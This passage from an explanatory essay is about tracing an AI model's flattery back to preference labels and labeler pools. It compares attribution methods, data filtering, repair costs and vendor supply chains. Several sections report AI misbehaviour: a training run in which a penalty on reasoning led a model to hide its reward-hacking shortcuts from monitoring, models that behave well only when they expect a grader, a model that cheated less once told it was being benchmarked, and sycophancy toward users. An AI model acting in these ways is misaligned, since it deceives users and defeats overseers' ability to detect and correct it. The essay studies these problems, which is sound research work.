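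An AUC of 0.711 is high enough to help choose which labels to inspect, but much too low to justify deleting labels automatically. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that catches about half of the flipped labels would also flag a fifth of the unflipped ones. Because only 4.17% of labels were flipped, about nine out of ten flagged labels would be unflipped.

The top of the list is more reliable. Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original dataset, without planted errors, using a test set aimed at length bias. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. They judged 38 of the other suspicious labels correct and 15 to be ties.

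The results depend heavily on the test set. The sycophancy test set contained 171 pairs in which the better answer was helpful and objective, though 50 pairs were enough for good results. But when the researchers took test pairs from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. An investigator tracing flattery about poems should therefore build the test set from similar poems and answers.

Min and colleagues also simulated a labeler, Bob, who gave the wrong weight to qualities such as correctness and length. Influence scores based on an expert's labels helped adjust Bob's weights, and his agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%. In a real trace, the same approach might show which qualities a labeler pool weights too heavily. But Bob was a formula that scored each quality exactly as the expert did, and human labelers often won't do that.

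### How reliable the scores are

The planted labels did not come from labelers, so the experiment could test only whether influence scores find bad labels, not whether they identify a bad labeler pool. Broader tests suggest caution even about finding bad labels, which is the easier task.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for data attribution methods, which link a model's behavior to its training examples. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and scored each method on how close to the top of its list the unsafe ones appeared, with 1 as a perfect score. When they added safe look-alikes, such as polite refusals of toxic requests, the score of one attribution method, DataInf, fell from 0.552 to 0.304 on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The score of WildGuard, a classifier built to recognize unsafe text, fell only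 from 0.827 to 0.817.

Other answers can resemble flattery too. For example, an influence score might not separate the gushing verdict from an answer that opens kindly and then points out two clichés. A simple classifier for flattery, or a current chatbot with good instructions, is therefore worth trying first. However, no method was best at all of the benchmark's tasks, and attribution beat keyword search at finding the sources of facts once Jiao and colleagues had removed the overlap in wording.

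Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, could check the answers more directly. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the cases in which only the model trained with those sentences had learned it. Then they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of these sentences contained the pattern. For facts, the best methods reached only 35% on one body of text and 26% on another. Many of the other sentences were related to the fact but didn't state it, such as those that mentioned Paris without France. The researchers warn that such mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame".

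Different attribution methods also point to different data. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models. Some methods used gradients, as influence functions do, while others used the model's internal activity, the meaning of the text, or shared words. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy reliably exceeded 75% only within the same family of methods, and it rarely passed 65% between families.

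Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the conclusion they want. A lab that wants to leave a vendor would have a motive to do this, and an honest investigator might do it by accident after trying several methods. It's safer to choose the method and test set before looking at any results, then confirm the finding by relabeling or retraining.

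The scores also depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that a preference pair that helps one model can harm another, so an investigator should compute influence on the reward model that was actually used. They also found that pairs with medium scores made better training data than pairs with the highest scores, which led models to fit a few comparisons too closely. A lab that keeps only the labels with the highest influence scores could therefore get a worse reward model.

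### Removing the flagged data and retraining

An investigator most wants to know whether the misbehavior disappears once the lab removes the flagged data. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested this on demonstrations. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics, and the model trained on this mixture did so 18.7% of the time. They then used several methods to pick 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained.

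| How they chose what to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence scores (a method called EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shifts in the model's internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| A classifier trained on internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| A chatbot that read every example | 97% | 0% |
| The known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

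Influence scores did little better than chance, although they found most of the bad examples. The provenance record worked perfectly and required no computation. The chatbot also worked perfectly, but bad financial advice is easy to recognize on reading. A preference label such as "A over B" gives a chatbot much less information, because one labeler pool's flattering choices look the same as another's.

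Rosser and Lee then tested behaviors that a model had learned from an ordinary set of demonstrations with no planted data, such as using bold text, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked as most responsible. In nearly every case, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only refusal of harmful requests clearly declined. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make such wording less common in the model's responses.

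They suspect that the model had learned most of these habits earlier, as part of a general assistant personality, and that almost any demonstrations would bring them out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of the habits. The experiments used a shortened training process and about 25,000 demonstrations, so a full run or a set of preference labels might behave differently. Even so, a failed removal does not prove that pool A's labels were harmless, because the labels could have strengthened flattery that the model had already learned elsewhere.

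### Rebuilding lost IDs

If the dataset arrived without IDs, an investigator may still be able to recover some of the missing information. The pool is often easier to identify than the individual labeler. Suppose invoices show that pool A did 40% of the work in week 3 and none in week 5, with pool B doing the rest. If A's labelers prefer the flattering response in 65% of comparisons and B's in 50%, flattery should win 56% of comparisons in week 3 and 50% in week 5. Fitting a line to many such weeks can reveal the 15-point gap even though no label has an ID. But the estimate would also include the effect of anything else that varied with pool A's share of the work, such as the number of poems.

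The labels alone are much less promising. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a toy case in which a model recovered the separate tastes of two annotators from unmarked comparisons. It worked because the researchers told the model that there were two annotators and how each made choices, both of which a real investigator would have to guess. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that without such knowledge, anonymous comparisons can't even reveal the average of different groups' reward scores. They also show that knowing two labels came from the same person, without knowing who it was, allows a better approximation. A vendor that has lost its codes may still have session or payment records that link labels in this way.

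Written explanations reveal more about who wrote them. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. The annotators had steady habits. One wrote the longest explanations, while another used the most words like "might" and most often wrote in the first person. With the effect of the sentences' content reduced, a classifier identified the writer of a single explanation about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it averaged 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time.

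However, the investigator can average 50 explanations by one person only if they already know that one person wrote them. The classifier also needed training examples with known authors, and it only had to choose among four people, not 100. The method would therefore be most useful when labels still carry a code such as V-0093 but nobody knows which person or pool the code belonged to. It could also reveal that the writing under one code changed abruptly, perhaps because someone else had rented the account. Labelers have reason to object to the method, since a lab could use it to identify workers who had been promised pseudonyms.

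Chatbots would blur these signatures. If half the labelers in pool A have the same chatbot write their explanations, they will sound alike, and the classifier may sort labels by chatbot instead of by person. A labeler who uses a chatbot only for difficult pairs may look like two people. If the two pools prefer different chatbots, the style could reveal the pool quite well until one pool switches.

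A match in style doesn't prove authorship either. Chen and colleagues also trained language models to imitate particular annotators, and the models' output became recognizable as the writing of the annotators they imitated. Prompting a model with 50 of an annotator's examples worked less reliably, so casual impersonation is probably still difficult. A lab could guard against impersonation by collecting supervised writing samples from every labeler at the start of a project, but a lab that organized would probably also have kept the labeler IDs and have less need to match styles.

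## Choosing a repair when the trace stops

Suppose an investigator can't tell from payment records or writing style who made the labels. The investigator knows the flattery came through a dataset of 100,000 preference labels, but not which pool, batch or guideline caused it. The model is still misleading people about their poems and business plans, so the lab has to choose a repair anyway.

### Six repairs and what they cost

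The price of a new label depends on who makes it. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human preference label costs about $1.30, counting only the labeler's pay. The estimate is based on an older project that spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 items. Experts cost far more, with recruiters now offering attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a label would cost about $10.60 if a lawyer spent 95 seconds on it, as Nora did on the poem.

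The table uses the $1.30 figure and the earlier example, in which pool A made 20,000 of the labels, all under version 4 of the guideline. The suspicious batch has 4,000 labels. "Retraining" means refitting the reward model if the labels have changed, then repeating reinforcement learning.

| Repair | What the lab must know first | Rough cost | What happens if it misjudged the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
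| Drop a batch | Which labels belong to the batch | No new labels, or $5,200 to replace them; retraining | The flattery stays, and the model loses good labels, perhaps its only ones on some topic |
| Rewrite the guideline and relabel | Which labels came from which version | $26,000; retraining | The same people make the same choices under the new wording |
| Replace the pool | Who did the work, including subcontractors | $26,000, plus recruitment; retraining | New people follow the same bad guideline |
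| Remove a reward signal | What else the signal encourages | No new labels; retraining | Useful behavior fades, and the flattery may stay |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | Nothing about the cause | Almost nothing | Flattery returns wherever the instruction is missing |
| Penalize the behavior | How to detect it reliably | $1,300 to check a detector on 1,000 answers; retraining | The cause stays, and flattery may take forms the detector misses |

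Large developers are used to paying for retraining. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies also use computing power for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A few extra runs of the last training stages would add little to what they already spend.

Replacing a pool of labelers can fail without the lab noticing. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese data industry, describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the work paid 1.5 to 3 yuan an item, or about 22 to 44 cents. A lab that changed its main vendor in such a market might get the same subcontractor and the same labelers through the new vendor.

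A prompt instruction is a sensible first step because it can protect users within minutes. OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-5.5's references to goblins. But the lab should keep testing the model without the instruction, or it won't know whether a later repair has worked. Customers who build products on the model may also write their own prompts and leave the instruction out.

### Why missing records favor a penalty

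If the lab has pool IDs, it can drop pool A's 20,000 labels and retrain on the other 80,000. That requires no new labels, so it costs even less than checking a flattery detector.

Without pool IDs, the lab would have to replace all 100,000 labels to be sure of replacing pool A's. That would cost $130,000 at $1.30 each, or over $1 million with lawyers. The penalty would still cost about $1,300 in labels, a hundredth of the $130,000, because a detector works the same way whoever caused the flattery.

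The lab can also apply a penalty on its own, without having to persuade a former vendor to search its backups. Measured flattery will probably then drop on the same chart that showed the problem.

AI labels could narrow the price gap. Banerjee and colleagues had a language model judge about 106,000 pairs of answers for roughly $1,050, even though it judged each pair 32 times. A lab could relabel the whole dataset with declared AI feedback for about that much. But relabeling would also discard everything else the model had learned from people's choices, and the AI judge might favor flattering answers too. Before switching, the lab should have the judge and some carefully supervised people label a few hundred of the same pairs.

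The penalty's advantage also shrinks over time, because the lab will need to apply it again to every new model trained on the same dataset. If the lab uses a penalty, it should first save a copy of the model, since the investigator will have less flattery to study afterward.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty made misbehavior harder to see. The penalty was for shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces while working toward an answer.

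According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only the telltale words would have reported an improvement.

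In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence about what caused the shortcuts, since reinforcement learning can encourage them without the penalty. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

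One small run can't show that penalties fail in general. The penalty in that run applied to what the model wrote about its shortcuts. A flattery penalty would apply to the model's answers, so if those contain less flattery, users are reading less of it.

The same problem can still arise when a detector measures something easier to change than the misbehavior. Training against a detector that counts compliments might stop the model from calling poems luminous but leave it advising people to send weak ones to magazines, which does more harm. A lab can check for this by counting how often the model recommends submitting poems that good editors would reject, and leaving that count out of the reward.

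A penalty might also teach the model to behave well only where it expects a grader to reward that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this possibility on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. They taught one copy that its grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and they taught the other the reverse.

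The copies then had to promise not to use a forbidden tool that they needed for a coding task. What the documents had said about the grader affected the late checkpoint's honesty far more than the early checkpoint's. A model like this might avoid flattery only in conversations that resemble its training.

### Four tests of a claimed cause

Whichever repair it prefers, a lab can put the claimed cause through four tests:

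- The cause predicts where else the behavior appears.
- Removing the cause removes the behavior.
- Restoring it brings the behavior back.
- The repair holds on cases that nobody used to find the cause.

The easiest way to test an explanation is to make predictions from it, because this needs no retraining. If version 4 of the guideline taught the model to flatter, the model should also flatter about other things that labelers judged under version 4, perhaps cover letters, and flatter less about topics that only version 3 covered. The investigator should write these predictions down before looking at the model's answers. A wrong prediction weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because habits can spread beyond the training that encouraged them, as the goblin habit did.

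Removal is stronger evidence, but it can mislead a lab with many suspects. Suppose the investigator tries removing ten innocent datasets, each with a 10% chance of seeming to matter. The chance that at least one seems guilty is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If the lab also requires the flattery to return when it restores the dataset, this probability falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, assuming the two results are independent.

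Restoration is also useful after a lab has made several repairs at once. If the lab dropped a reward signal, filtered its data and rewrote the guideline in the same week, it can restore the originals one at a time and see which brings the flattery back. Labs may be reluctant to pay for deliberately making a worse model, but a small copy that nobody outside the lab will use is enough for a first attempt.

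A lab could sharpen these tests by borrowing a design from Højmark and colleagues, who compared two opposite sets of documents because a single set might have changed the model's behavior just by drawing attention to a topic. The lab could have labelers judge the same pairs under versions 3 and 4, then train one model on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same.

The researchers also checked their method on models whose habits they already knew. For a model that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to game its grader, the gap in behavior between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A lab can similarly plant a known fault in a dataset and check whether its tests find it.

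The final test needs new cases that resemble ordinary conversations rather than a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), one sentence telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark reduced its cheating on a task from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, but if the result holds up, an obvious flattery test could make a failed repair look successful.

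Better measurements of training itself may eventually replace some of this trial and error. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the root cause.

### Averaging and quality filters

One objection to this effort is that no single pool should matter much, because a lab combines labels from many pools and filters out the worst. This is largely true for a small pool. Suppose a pool supplies a share s of the labels and chooses the flattering answer with probability 1/2 + g, while everyone else is neutral. The reward model's bonus for flattery is then about 4sg. Reinforcement learning can raise the odds of a flattering answer to as much as e^(4sg/β) to 1, by the same formula as for overused words, where β is again the strength of the penalty for drift. The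 table shows results for a pool like A, with g at 15 percentage points.

| Pool's share of the labels | Bonus for flattery | Odds with β = 0.1 | Odds with β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.012 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 3.3 to 1 | about 400 to 1 |

Even if training stops well short of these odds, a pool that supplies a fifth of the labels is worth finding. A small pool can also matter if it is the only one labeling a topic. For example, a pool that supplies 2% of all labels might supply every label on medical questions in Italian, with no other pool to balance its labelers' preferences. Averaging across pools also can't remove a bias that every pool got from the same guideline.

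Filtering the data may not help when the fault lies in how people made their choices. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit votes, and in all three model families the trained models did worse than the untrained ones. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not close the gap with a dataset whose annotators followed explicit guidelines. Two vendors' datasets would probably differ less than these two, because Reddit voters differ from a vendor's labelers and forum comments differ from chatbot answers in many ways.

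Suppliers can also prepare for a buyer's checks. Huxiu describes labelers doing the first 5% of an order carefully and padding out the other 95%. A lab that inspected only the first delivery would find little wrong, but a random sample of the whole order would reveal the padding.

Some buyers apparently don't trust averaging. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that AI developers test each vendor's data separately to see whether it improves the model, and permanently blacklist vendors whose data is poor. This protects well against padding, but pool A might still pass. If its labels improve the scores the buyer measures, and the buyer doesn't measure flattery, the buyer may even order more.

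### AI feedback and automatic checks

Another objection is that human labels are becoming less important as developers use more AI feedback and more tasks that software can check. Banerjee and colleagues found some evidence for this. At equal spending, synthetic preference data always did at least as well as human data. For general helpfulness, the best human dataset did better than the synthetic data in two of three model families, but only at a budget of $13,000. All the models were small, and another language model judged the results, though its judgments matched those of two of the researchers about as often as the two agreed with each other.

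The current share of human feedback in leading models is hard to establish. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data alongside instruction data, tool-use data and new reinforcement learning methods, but doesn't give the proportions. Spending is the best available clue, and it is rising. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarizes a report by The Information on Mercor's finances. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million for those six months.

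Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese labs also pay US data-labeling companies about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That figure covers more than preference labels.

Estimates of how this compares with computing costs seem to conflict. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* defends the claim in its title. But Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people about reinforcement learning tasks for the research group Epoch AI, expect spending on computing power to far exceed spending on those tasks. They cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. The disagreement may come largely from counting different things, since research computing covers far more than training one model.

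Judging by spending also overstates the human share of the labels. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that a lab spending 90% of its budget on human preference data and 10% on synthetic data would still get about 14 synthetic examples for every human one. Human labels could therefore be a small minority even at a lab that pays Mercor a great deal, so an investigator shouldn't assume that human labels caused a model's flattery.

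But much of the human work has moved to writing tasks and the criteria for grading them. Few tasks outside programming have an objective test of quality, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards, according to ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One of its writers, identified by the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people writing requests, ideal answers and lists of criteria.

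These tasks come through much the same supply chain as preference labels. Barber and Denain name Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing among the sellers. One researcher they interviewed raised a familiar worry about contractors: "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?"

Automatic checks contain human mistakes too. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and Huxiu reports that an audit of 138 of its problems found substantive faults in 59.4%. The audited problems may not have been typical of the set. The set was also a benchmark rather than training data, but its tests worked the same way as a reward.

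A mistake in a grading rubric can have more influence than a mistaken preference label because the model may attempt the same task 64 or 128 times. A rubric that gives a point for a "positive tone" would reward flattery on every attempt. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing power on each. Vendors sell some tasks to several labs, since exclusive rights cost four or five times as much, so one contractor's rubric could teach the same habit to competing models.

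Rubrics are easier to trace than preference labels because an investigator can read the words "positive tone" in a rubric, while a label of "A over B" records no reason for the choice. But the wording doesn't show whether the lab, the vendor or one contractor wanted it there, and the investigator needs to know that to decide what to repair.

### In-house pipelines

Labs can also lose track of causes in work they do themselves. Google's accidental penalty happened in its own training, and an in-house team can overwrite a guideline or change two things in the same week as easily as a vendor can. This matters more as labs bring outsourced work in-house. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently, partly to avoid vendors' margins and keep training priorities secret.

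The objection is right that ending outsourcing would not make every behavior traceable, since confounding is just as hard to undo when the labelers are employees. But a suspected problem is easier to investigate when the labeling was done in-house. Google could analyze an old training run and compare it with a similar one without asking another company for records or permission, while a lab whose vendor has closed a project may have nobody to ask.

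In-house work makes good records easier to keep, but someone still has to keep them. If the lab hired all 100 labelers but still saved their choices without IDs, it would have just as much trouble finding another pool like pool A.
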